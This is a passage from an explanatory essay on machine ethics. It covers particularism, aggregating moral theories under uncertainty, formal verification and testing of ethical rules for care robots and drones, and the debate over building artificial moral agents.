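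Holism alone therefore does not make morality impossible to codify. Particularists must also show that the list of conditions never ends. McKeever and Ridge argue that it must end, because otherwise nobody could reliably judge new cases. Their critics reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that even wise people may be less reliable in new situations than this argument assumes.

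### What a finite table can hold

The philosopher Selim Berker makes the dispute more exact by imagining a function that takes all the reasons in a situation, and whether each counts for or against an action, and returns whether the action is right or wrong. He argues that particularists are committed to saying that nobody could write this function down in finite form.

In a restricted domain, designers can always assign a verdict to every combination of the features they have chosen. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten features give 1,024, and a robot could store the verdicts in a table. The same feature could count for an action in one row and against it in the next, as Dancy's view allows. A robot could use such a table even though generalists and particularists agree that it would not be a set of moral principles, because it would explain nothing and include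 much that is irrelevant.

A table that lists the right action for each combination of features can fail in two ways. Two situations may look the same in the table but differ in a way that changes the right action. Each yes-or-no feature that designers add to separate them doubles the number of rows, and a table with 20 features has more than a million. Filling in a feature may also take moral judgement. MedEthEx requires an input for whether a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous, and a health worker has to decide that. A table with that column codifies only the part of the judgement that comes after the health worker's decision.

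So a particularist can still object in a restricted domain, but the objection is to the list of features. How much the objection matters depends on how often something outside the list changes the right action, and on what happens when it does.

### A refusal that nobody listed

Consider the reminder robot again, at a time when missing the dose has begun to put the patient at risk. He refuses the tablet. Under its rules, the robot reminds him again and emails the nurse if he refuses a second time. Its designers did not list any of these invented reasons for refusing:

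| The patient's reason | What a good nurse would do | Effect of the robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet makes him drowsy and his brother is about to phone before an operation | Come back after the call | He gets an unwelcome reminder |
| The tablet is a different colour from yesterday's, and he thinks it is the wrong one | Take it away and check the prescription | The robot urges him to take a tablet that may harm him |
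| He is lonely and knows that refusing brings the nurse | Sit with him for a while | The right person comes, but with the wrong explanation |

The rules work tolerably well in the first and last cases. They are dangerous in the middle case, because preventing harm is a reason to give a reminder only if the tablet is the right one. Dancy would call the tablet being the right one an enabling condition. The designers never wrote this condition down, probably because it seemed too obvious.

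Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, warns that hard-wired commands leave a robot with no course of action in a situation nobody programmed it to handle. The tablet case is worse because the robot has a course of action, but it is the wrong one.

The philosopher Richard Holton's work suggests a partial solution. He reads "lying is wrong" as a claim that an action is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. A robot cannot confirm that no other principle applies, but it can sometimes detect that one might. Its designers could add a rule that when a patient refuses for a reason not on the list, the robot stops reminding him and asks whether it may pass his words on to the nurse.

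All three patients would do better under this rule. The man with the strange tablet would presumably say yes, but the designers would still have to decide what the robot does if he says no and the risk is severe. The rule doesn't help a patient who gives no reason, and it needs software that can recognise an unfamiliar reason. A language model might do that well, but it could also misclassify an odd reason as a familiar one.

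Approximate rules are good enough for some decisions on a ward, where most mistakes are small and the robot can hand the problem to someone with better judgement. A drone is in a worse position because the people it observes can't explain themselves to it, though it can hold fire and refer the decision to an operator. Even so, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, but he still finds something ethically problematic about it.

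### Whether machines can only follow rules

The argument also assumes that a machine's moral judgement would have to come from a code. Purves and colleagues say little to defend this assumption. Danaher replies in Philosophical Disquisitions that programmers don't need to state any principles, because they can have a machine infer its own from many sample cases. Delphi, for instance, learned from recorded judgements. Danaher adds that engineers might one day copy how a human brain works, although that technique is in its infancy.

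The argument seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. In the broad sense, a trained model that gave the right answer in every case would be a code, because it is a finite program, even though nobody could read it. A computer does need a code in this sense. But McDowell's claim was about codes that people could draw up, so it gives little reason to think that no program could do the job. In the narrow sense, a code is a list of readable moral principles. McDowell's claim is plausible in this sense, but machines no longer need such a list.

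Purves and colleagues could answer that no program can supply what moral judgement requires. They leave open what that is, but mention consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and particular judgements until they fit together. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never replicate the intuitive knowledge people use to make decisions. Danaher considers these claims too uncertain to justify a ban. *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) also argues from principle, using the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Designers can still give a reminder robot a time limit despite this result.

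In a small-scale test, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing them to die. Each description came with a verdict, but he gave the network no moral principles. It learned to classify new cases. This is some evidence that a machine does not need explicit rules, but the descriptions already picked out the relevant facts, such as whether someone had acted in self-defence, and a robot on a ward would have to identify those facts itself.

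Guarini was more doubtful about *reclassification*. People sometimes change their minds about earlier cases after meeting a hard one, and to do this they usually have to work out what distinguishes the cases. That looks much more like using principles. GenEth leaves working out the distinction to the ethicist.

Dancy's own account of moral learning is surprisingly compatible with machine learning. He compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without relying on a single core meaning. Experience likewise teaches people the range of differences that cruelty or tact can make. A language model also learns a word from its many uses. A particularist may doubt that the model understands cruelty, but can hardly base that doubt on its not having been given a definition.

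### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues separately object that even a machine that always did the right thing could not do it for the right reasons. They believe a machine has no attitudes, so it cannot take a fact, such as a soldier's surrender, as a reason to hold fire.

They distinguish between getting the facts wrong, carrying out a good decision badly and making a moral mistake, and they concede that a machine might make fewer of the first two kinds of mistake than a person. In an example with invented numbers, Danaher compares a human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, with a machine that acts without moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong targets.

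In reply, Purves and colleagues appeal to just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight, which they read as requiring people to fight with the right intentions. They imagine a soldier who joins up because he hates the enemy's race but kills only legitimate targets. Most people would object to sending him, even though he acts no differently from his comrades. Most would also object to a policy of recruiting sociopaths who cannot appreciate moral reasons, and Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like such a recruit.

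The racist soldier is a weak comparison because his motive is bad, whereas a machine has no motive. People may also worry about what he will do when nobody is watching. The sociopath is a better comparison, but some of the unease about him may also come from doubts about how he will behave. If testers could establish that he would make a quarter as many mistakes as other soldiers, it is not obvious that a commander should refuse to deploy him.

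Purves and colleagues say that a large enough improvement in conduct could outweigh the objection. They accept, for example, that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be worse in one respect than an ordinary mine, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, but its better discrimination between the two would count heavily in its favour. They direct the objection at life-or-death decisions, so it has less force against a robot that decides when to repeat a reminder. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, consider robots' moral decisions more widely and find it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy.

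### An app for a son's decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that moral decisions are personal in a way that calculations are not. In his main example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

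Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone could do the sum for Brian, and if the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he acted sensibly. Adam can't hand over his decision in this way, and if he comes to regret it, the remorse will be his own.

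Sparrow argues that the force of moral advice also depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced a similar decision and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life to give its words weight, and no face or body through which people could tell real remorse from an imitation. He concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that training it on a collection of ethical judgements would not change this.

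Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the example so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam knew his father best, but he can't decide and has so little time that he considers flipping a coin. In this version, asking Hal seems sensible, and Adam remains responsible for the result. Gogoshin also argues that most moral failures come from selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention, which may not affect a machine, and that a machine might detect what matters morally without being able to feel remorse.

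Hal is a good answer to the claim that only a person can give useful moral advice. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow's claim about moral agency, because Hal predicts Adam's values and, as Gogoshin grants, need not have any of its own. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes a more practical approach to remorse. It argues that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it, because they will sometimes make mistakes. Arkin's adaptor does a little of this without any feeling, by disabling weapons as its "guilt" score rises.

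Sparrow's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. But he denies that the choices are moral decisions for the machine, so the designers or users remain responsible for them. A hospital could accept this argument and still buy a reminder robot, but it could not tell a patient's family that the robot was to blame.

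### When moral theories disagree

Even if designers could formalise every moral theory perfectly, the theories would give different answers. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formalised utilitarian ethics, duty-based ethics and the doctrine of double effect, and found that they gave different judgements on a dilemma about a drone. Nallur found no consensus on which theory suits any particular domain. The Andersons propose keeping machines out of cases on which experts disagree, but a robot beside a patient who has refused his tablet has to do something, even if that is to wait.

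One approach is to treat the disagreement as *moral uncertainty*. Designers give each theory a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is to be correct. Suppose they have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts the patient's choice first and 0.4 in one that puts his health first. Each theory scores the robot's two options:

| Theory | Credence | Wait | Notify the nurse |
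|---|---|---|---|
| Choice first | 0.6 | +2 | −4 |
| Health first | 0.4 | −10 | +6 |

The simplest method is to follow the theory with the highest credence, so the robot waits. Another is to multiply each score by the theory's credence and add the results, which gives an *expected value*:

- Wait: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8
- Notify: 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 6 = 0

Under this method, the robot notifies the nurse. Designers think the health-first theory is less likely to be correct, but its scores are much further apart, so more seems to be at stake if it is correct.

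Following the favoured theory ignores those stakes. It also makes the robot's decision depend on how designers count theories. If they split the choice-first theory into two versions, each with a credence of 0.3, the health-first theory becomes the favoured one at 0.4. The robot would then notify the nurse, although the designers' total credence in theories that favour waiting is still 0.6.

### Why there is no neutral scale

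Expected value has a different problem, because its result depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the designers halve all the health-first scores, to −5 for waiting and +3 for notifying. The expected values become −0.8 for waiting and −1.2 for notifying, so the robot waits. The decision switches from notifying to waiting when the health-first scores shrink to about 56% of their original size.

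Halving the health-first theory's scores does not change its ranking of notifying above waiting or its choices between risky options, because the gaps between the scores keep the same proportions. Similarly, a difference of 10 degrees Celsius between two days is the same as a difference of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Physicists can convert between the two temperature scales because both measure the same thing. The two moral theories differ on what there is to measure, and neither contains a rule for converting its scores into the other's. Some theories only rank actions and provide no meaningful scores. Bonnemains and colleagues doubt more generally that ethical considerations in real situations could fit on a single scale.

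Designers could rescale each theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.6 and notifying 0.4. With only two options, the one with more credence behind it always wins, so rescaling discards the information about stakes that expected value was meant to use.

The designers could instead rescale each theory by the widest gap between options in any decision the robot might face. This is possible in a restricted domain because the designers have a list of those decisions. Suppose the widest gap is 30 points for the choice-first theory and 16 for the health-first theory. In the present case the gaps are 6 and 16, which become 0.2 and 1. Multiplying by the credences gives 0.12 in favour of waiting and 0.4 in favour of notifying, so the robot notifies the nurse. But the result depends on which other decisions are on the list. Removing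 the one with the 30-point gap could change what the robot does about this patient.

### Combining theories by voting

Voting methods avoid the problem of scale because they use only each theory's ranking. Each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence. With two options, voting again favours waiting by 0.6 to 0.4, so the methods differ only when there are more than two options. If the robot can also explain the risk to the patient again, that option scores +1 under the choice-first theory, just below waiting. Under the health-first theory it scores +7, just above notifying, because a patient who understands the risk may take the tablet willingly.

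The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each theory that ranks it first, one for each that ranks it second and none for each that ranks it last, with each theory's points multiplied by the credence in that theory. A *pairwise* vote compares the options two at a time to find one that beats each of the others.

| Method | Wait | Explain | Notify | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured theory | First | Second | Third | Wait |
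| Expected value, original scale | −2.8 | 3.4 | 0 | Explain |
| Expected value, health-first scores halved | −0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 | Explain |
| Borda count | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Explain |
| Pairwise vote | Beats both others | Beats notify | Loses to both | Wait |

The Borda count rewards a compromise that both theories rank fairly high. Its weakness is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. If the designers removed "notify" from the list, waiting would beat explaining by 0.6 to 0.4. The pairwise vote does not have this weakness here, but with two theories it simply follows the one with more credence. With three theories it may have no winner. Suppose the credences and rankings are:

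- 0.40: wait, explain, notify
- 0.35: explain, notify, wait
- 0.25: notify, wait, explain

Waiting beats explaining by 0.65 to 0.35, explaining beats notifying by 0.75 to 0.25, and notifying beats waiting by 0.60 to 0.40. These results form a cycle, so the designers would need another rule to choose among the three options.

Choosing a voting method is therefore a moral choice too, but its consequences are easy to inspect in a domain with three or four actions. Designers can try several methods and scales beforehand and see whether the answer changes. In the two-theory example, explaining has the highest expected value unless designers shrink the health-first scores to less than about 9% of their original size, so the result is fairly robust to changes in scale. When the answer depends on the method, the machine could leave the choice to a person. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a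 machine could give its operator arguments for and against each decision from several ethical frameworks.

Someone must also supply the credence of 0.6. A hospital's ethics committee might settle on it after a long discussion, while the patient may be quite certain that whether he takes the tablet is up to him.

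## Checking in advance what a machine will do

Once a hospital has decided how its reminder robot should weigh a patient's choice against his health, it needs to know whether the robot will act on that decision. It would like to find out before the robot reaches the ward. This involves three separate questions, which need different methods:

| Question | Method | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules consistent with each other? | Automated logic checks | Consistent rules can still be bad rules |
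| Does the machine follow the rules? | Formal verification and testing | The answer covers only what is in the model or the tests |
| Is following the rules right? | Judgement by experts, patients and others | People may disagree, and no calculation settles it |

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every state the model can reach.

### Finding rules that conflict

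Rules that look sensible one at a time can leave a robot with nothing it is allowed to do. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that searches sets of SLEEC rules for such problems. Two rules from their home robot, put in plain words, are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call the emergency services within 300 seconds.
- When a person is on the floor and does not assent to a call, do not call the emergency services.

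If the alarm sounds while someone on the floor is refusing help, the robot must break one of these rules. The tool reports the situation and the conflicting clauses, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. This choice is fairly easy because a fire also endangers the neighbours, so the writers could add an exception for fires to the second rule.

The tool finds the conflict by translating the rules into logical formulas and passing them to a solver, a program that looks for a way to make them all true at once. A *situational conflict* exists if the robot can reach a situation without breaking any rule but cannot go on from there without breaking one. Deadlines can cause such a conflict, as in an example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024). One rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another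 rule forbids opening them for the next 30 minutes, which is all the time left.

Other conflicts arise only when a patient changes their mind. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applied the tool to a system that monitors patients' vital signs. One rule requires the system to track a patient outdoors once outdoor tracking has started, but another forbids this after the patient has limited their consent. If the patient limits consent during a walk, the system has no permitted way to continue.

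The tool also looks for *redundant* rules, which the other rules already imply. The solver combines all the other rules with the opposite of the rule being checked. If they cannot all be true, no behaviour can break this rule while obeying the others, so the rule adds nothing. For example, "alert a nurse within ten minutes of a fall" is redundant if another rule sets a limit of four minutes. This does no harm unless someone later relaxes the four-minute limit to fifteen, because the robot will still have to alert the nurse within ten. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking for redundancy last, because contradictory rules logically imply everything, which would make any other rule look redundant.

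Such problems seem to be common. In a study of an earlier version of the tool, eight specialists, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 problems in them.

One of the tool's checks comes closer to testing whether the rules are right. Users describe something that should never happen, and the tool looks for a way it could happen while the robot follows every rule. This check could have revealed that the rehabilitation robot encourages patients who are in pain, as long as it used the same priority order as the robot. But a user would have had to enter "encourages a patient in pain" as a concern, and anyone who had thought of that could probably have found the fault by reading the rule.

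### Consistent rules with a factor missing

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, checked rules for a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. Fuzzy logic turns each number into degrees of categories such as "low" and "medium", and the rules use these to estimate the risk and choose an action:

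| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept refusal | Accept refusal | Accept refusal |
| Medium | Accept refusal | Try again later | Try again now |
| High | Try again later | Try again now | Try again now |

Dyoub and Lisi turned the rules into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars stand for rules. Tokens move from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. A checker can follow the tokens to find rules that contradict or repeat each other, form loops or lead nowhere. The rules had none of these errors.

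After the rules had passed every structural check, Dyoub and Lisi compared them with a reference model based on medical experts' judgement. The rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the experts had considered. After adding this factor, Dyoub and Lisi calculated the results for two test cases, each of which needed a score above 0.70. One scored 0.72. The other concerned a moderately ill patient in good mental condition who faced medium long-term consequences. The robot should have tried again later, but that action scored only 0.64, so the rules still did not match the experts' judgement.

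The experts' model is also open to dispute. Under both versions, the robot tries again later if a severely ill patient in good mental condition refuses. Dyoub and Lisi adapted the case from MedEthEx, which would accept the refusal if the patient's decision were fully autonomous. Both sets of rules could be consistent, so a hospital couldn't use consistency to choose between them. Dyoub and Lisi have so far built only the part of the system that calculates risk and have not tested the rules on a robot.

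### Exploring every state

A consistent set of rules is useless if the program doesn't follow it. A test runs the program once, from one starting point, while *model checking* explores every sequence of steps a model allows and checks whether a stated property always holds.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used this method on the program that makes decisions for an unmanned aircraft. Their checker, AJPF, examines the program itself instead of a separate description of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the proof therefore applies to the code that will run in operation, and that checking beforehand doesn't slow the machine down.

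The aircraft normally follows the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots must obey. If its usual plans run out or fail, it requests new ones from a route planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns the plan might violate. The designers rank these concerns, giving higher numbers to worse violations. The program compares the plans by their worst violations and, if those are equal, by their next worst.

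In one scenario, the brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up on a runway:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft (1), collision with the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft (1), collision with an airport worker (3) |
| Continue | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left. This ranking, like the one Dargasz's robot learns, does not account for how likely or serious each harm is, so a tiny risk of bumping into a worker would outrank the certain loss of the aircraft.

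Dennis and colleagues verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (2).
- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the rule on low flying (2) and risks collisions with objects on the ground (3) and with an aircraft (4).

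The program turns left first and, if that fails, returns to base. During the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the checker explored every combination of plans succeeding and failing. For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues proved this property:

*It is always the case that, if the chosen plan violates this concern, every other untried plan violates a concern that is at least as serious.*

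Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. This was a very small search, and it doesn't show how well the method scales. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

A proof also shows only that the program has the properties that were checked. Suppose the left turn had failed and a faulty program had chosen the emergency landing over returning to base. All four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks the most serious violation, a collision with an aircraft. But the landing is the worse plan, since it risks two further violations. Ruling out this mistake requires extra properties. Dennis and colleagues say that properties similar to these four can establish that the program always picks the most ethical option.

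The published code for the brake failure shows why someone must check the ranking as well. It lists the ranks in reverse, probably by mistake, so that hitting a manned aircraft is the least serious violation. A program with those ranks would continue straight towards the other aircraft, and it could still be proved to follow its policy.

### A correct choice with a bad result

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine in a form that AJPF could check. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the person is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put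 the person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

Dennis and colleagues also put the engine in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that nobody fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person. One person never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%.

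The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. When the second person fell into the hole, this move had left the hole between that person and the robot. The engine evaluates only one action at a time, so it could not predict that a harmless move would prevent a later rescue. A person still usually fell in, even though the engine followed its priorities correctly throughout.

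### What passed tests show

Winfield's physical robots had failed in another way, by switching back and forth between two stand-ins and often reaching neither. The simulated robot could not fail this way because it could reach any square in one step. Tests on a real machine include factors that a model leaves out, such as the time it takes to cross a room.

Passed tests are weaker evidence than they may seem, however. De Sanctis and colleagues found that their enforcement program chose the expected action in all 750 tests. If the program fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance to 5%:

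(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 750 tests, the bound is 3/750, or 0.4%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of passing all 750 tests would have been less than 5%.

A robot that made 100 decisions a day and failed 0.4% of the time would make a mistake every two or three days. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000, the developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

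The bound also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test cases. The test conditions were random, but on a ward some combinations are common and others hardly ever occur. If a fault appears in only one test case in a thousand, 750 tests will miss it 47% of the time. The 0.4% bound excludes failures caused by a faulty camera or a bad rule, which these tests could not reveal.

In a restricted domain, developers may be able to test every combination of conditions instead of a sample. The rehabilitation robot's rules have 23 clauses. If each clause had a single yes-or-no condition of its own, there would be about 8.4 million combinations. The model of the rules took an average of 1.68 milliseconds per test in the 750 tests, so at that rate a computer would test every combination in under four hours. Such testing would still miss faults that depend on the order of events, but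 model checking can find these.

### What proof leaves open

The most serious gap is between what the machine has recorded and what is true. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that their program picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", where a belief is a piece of stored information that may be wrong.

Suppose the sensors miss the airport worker when the brakes fail. Turning right appears to risk only damage to the aircraft, while turning left risks both that and hitting the runway lights, so the aircraft turns right, towards the worker. The program has still chosen the best plan according to its beliefs, so the accident does not contradict the proof.

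A proof also covers only the situations in the model. The aircraft's designers assumed they knew every context it could be in and that it would be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their rankings may not be comparable. A care robot might have one ranking for mealtimes that includes missed meals, and another for visits that includes breaches of privacy. If a visitor arrived at lunch, neither ranking would determine whether a missed meal or a breach of privacy was worse. Some newer work tries to model more of the surroundings. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith's method classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and takes account of changes in context and the presence of other agents. They demonstrated it on a drone.

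Even familiar situations can fall outside the proof. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the aircraft's design treats normal operation as ethical by default, on the assumption that developers have tested or verified it separately. An ordinary plan that endangered someone would therefore have no label indicating the danger.

Learned components are even harder to verify. Alaieri and Vellino argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that a robot that keeps learning from experience may not be entirely predictable beforehand or explainable afterwards. A proof about its program may no longer hold after it has learned more. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving high-level decisions to components that use explicit symbols and rules, so that engineers can verify the choices. For example, a learned image recogniser could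 identify what is on the runway while a verified program decides where to steer.

This division is sensible, but it moves much of the risk to the recogniser. The same would be true if a language model labelled the plans with ethical concerns. A proof would cover how the machine chooses between the labelled plans, but not whether the labels are right, and most of the moral judgement may be in deciding whether a plan threatens someone's dignity.

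### Monitors, fallbacks and logs

Engineers respond to these gaps with safeguards that work while the machine is running. One is a *runtime monitor*, such as De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer. The aircraft does something similar when it detects that a plan has failed and removes that plan from the list, so it can respond to an intruder who ignores the usual rules even if nobody has modelled the intruder's reasons. But a monitor that relies on the same camera as the machine will miss the same airport worker, so it needs a separate source of information.

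A *safe fallback* is an action the machine takes when it cannot do what it should. For example, the rehabilitation robot's mealtime rule gives it five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently, and it alerts a nurse if it fails. Switching tasks must also be safe, so De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a stable state first, which matters if it is handing someone a hot meal. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be another flight plan, which also needs checking.

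*Logs* help people find out what went wrong. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer records data for people to inspect. The verified aircraft program stored which plans were available, which it had tried and which concerns its chosen plan violated. Dennis and colleagues added these records for the proofs, but an investigator could use the same information to reconstruct a decision. Suppose the aircraft had turned right and hit the worker:

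| What the log shows | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The sensors detected nobody on the right | Sensors |
| The sensors detected the worker, but the right turn had no label for a collision with a person | Route planner |
| The label was there, but hitting a person ranked below hitting the lights | Ranking |
| The labels and ranks were correct, but the program chose to turn right | Decision program |
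| The program chose to turn left | Steering |

The log would need to include the camera images as well as the program's beliefs. Otherwise, the investigator could not tell whether the sensors had missed the worker or the worker had stepped out after the decision. The log would also need to identify which version of the ranking the program used, because the designers might have changed it since the accident.

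A log can show a learned component's inputs and outputs without showing why it produced those outputs. Alaieri and Vellino give the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Even its developers found it difficult to explain some of its mistakes against the champion Lee Se-dol. An investigator could still rerun the aircraft's image recogniser on the saved pictures and alter them to see what made it miss the worker, but only if the operator had kept the version that was running at the time.

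## Whether machines should be given moral decisions at all

A hospital could avoid much of this checking by choosing a robot that makes no moral decisions. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety, without real-time input from a person. They examine the reasons researchers have given for building one and find them all inadequate.

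In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and six others, including the Andersons and Winfield, answer the critique separately and often disagree with each other. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) defends moral machines for some settings and purposes.

### Robots in moral situations

Some researchers say moral machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, alerts the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on these alerts, but the operator still makes the decision.

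Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents, objects that Corti only assists the emergency operator. If an emergency service automated the operator's whole job, the software would take over the moral decisions too. Its designers could make it stop whenever a moral question arose, but few services would want such a machine. On this view, automating the job means automating its moral decisions, but people can still choose not to automate it. Winfield agrees with the critics that moral machines are not inevitable, but he considered the moratorium premature because the only robots that reasoned explicitly about ethics were a few laboratory prototypes.

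Moral machines would not be a good idea just because they were inevitable. The shortage of carers is a better reason to want them. The Andersons argue that if no trained person is available to help someone who wants to stay at home, it is better for a robot to help, as long as it behaves ethically. This is a good argument for care robots, but it supports giving them moral reasoning only if simpler robots could not do the work.

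### Safety instead of moral reasoning

The critics would instead make machines safe, limit where people use them and leave moral choices to people. For example, lawn mowers have blade guards, and nobody uses a chainsaw in a daycare centre. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this endangers nobody because it can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that designers who only want to prevent harm should call their machines safe robots, since the word "moral" can lead users to believe that a robot cares about them.

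Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue anyone either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

Even then, they would leave the judgement to a machine only if passing it to a person were impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This condition makes their argument much stronger for a self-driving car, which has no time to consult anyone before a crash, than for a reminder robot, which usually has hours.

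Fossa imagines a weak but clear-minded patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her, which wrongs her even though it never physically hurts her. A physically safe robot can therefore be morally unacceptable. But the robot may not need to reason about ethics to avoid this wrong, because a designer could program it to stop when she refuses.

Alejandro Rosas, another respondent, makes this point more generally. In a limited domain, programmers can use moral principles to write rules for each set of circumstances, and the robot only has to establish the facts. He expects robots to need moral reasoning of their own once they can learn about any subject and move freely. If he is right, restricting the domain removes much of the need for explicit ethical agents. However, like other fixed rules, these may not cover every case. For example, a patient may refuse a tablet for a reason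 the programmers didn't list.

Adam Poulsen would combine the two approaches. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, but locks the user out when a collision is imminent. Safety always comes first, and the robot adapts to the user's values within that limit. This works well for steering, where a collision could hurt someone else. If a medication robot also put safety first, and safety included the patient's own health, it would override every refusal that put the patient's health at risk.

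### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Another argument for moral machines is that the public would trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. They also find it inconsistent for researchers to say robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what they will do, yet expect people to trust the robots.

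Formosa and Ryan reply that there are two kinds of trust. People trust a car because it is reliable, but they trust a friend because they understand why the friend acts. An autonomous weapon that holds back when it detects a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb, but people can understand why it holds back. Winfield doubts that giving a robot ethics would make people trust it much more. He thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her robot, "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" If it then behaves as she expects, she may trust it. A robot with fixed rules could answer her and behave as she expects just as well.

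Moral machines might also refuse to help people misuse them, but the critics' examples show that misuse is hard to define. A car that will not start for a driver who has been drinking could trap a woman fleeing a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car unable to consider her situation is hardly an improvement. But the car would have to find out about the violence, and a drunk driver who just wanted to get home could also claim to be fleeing a violent partner.

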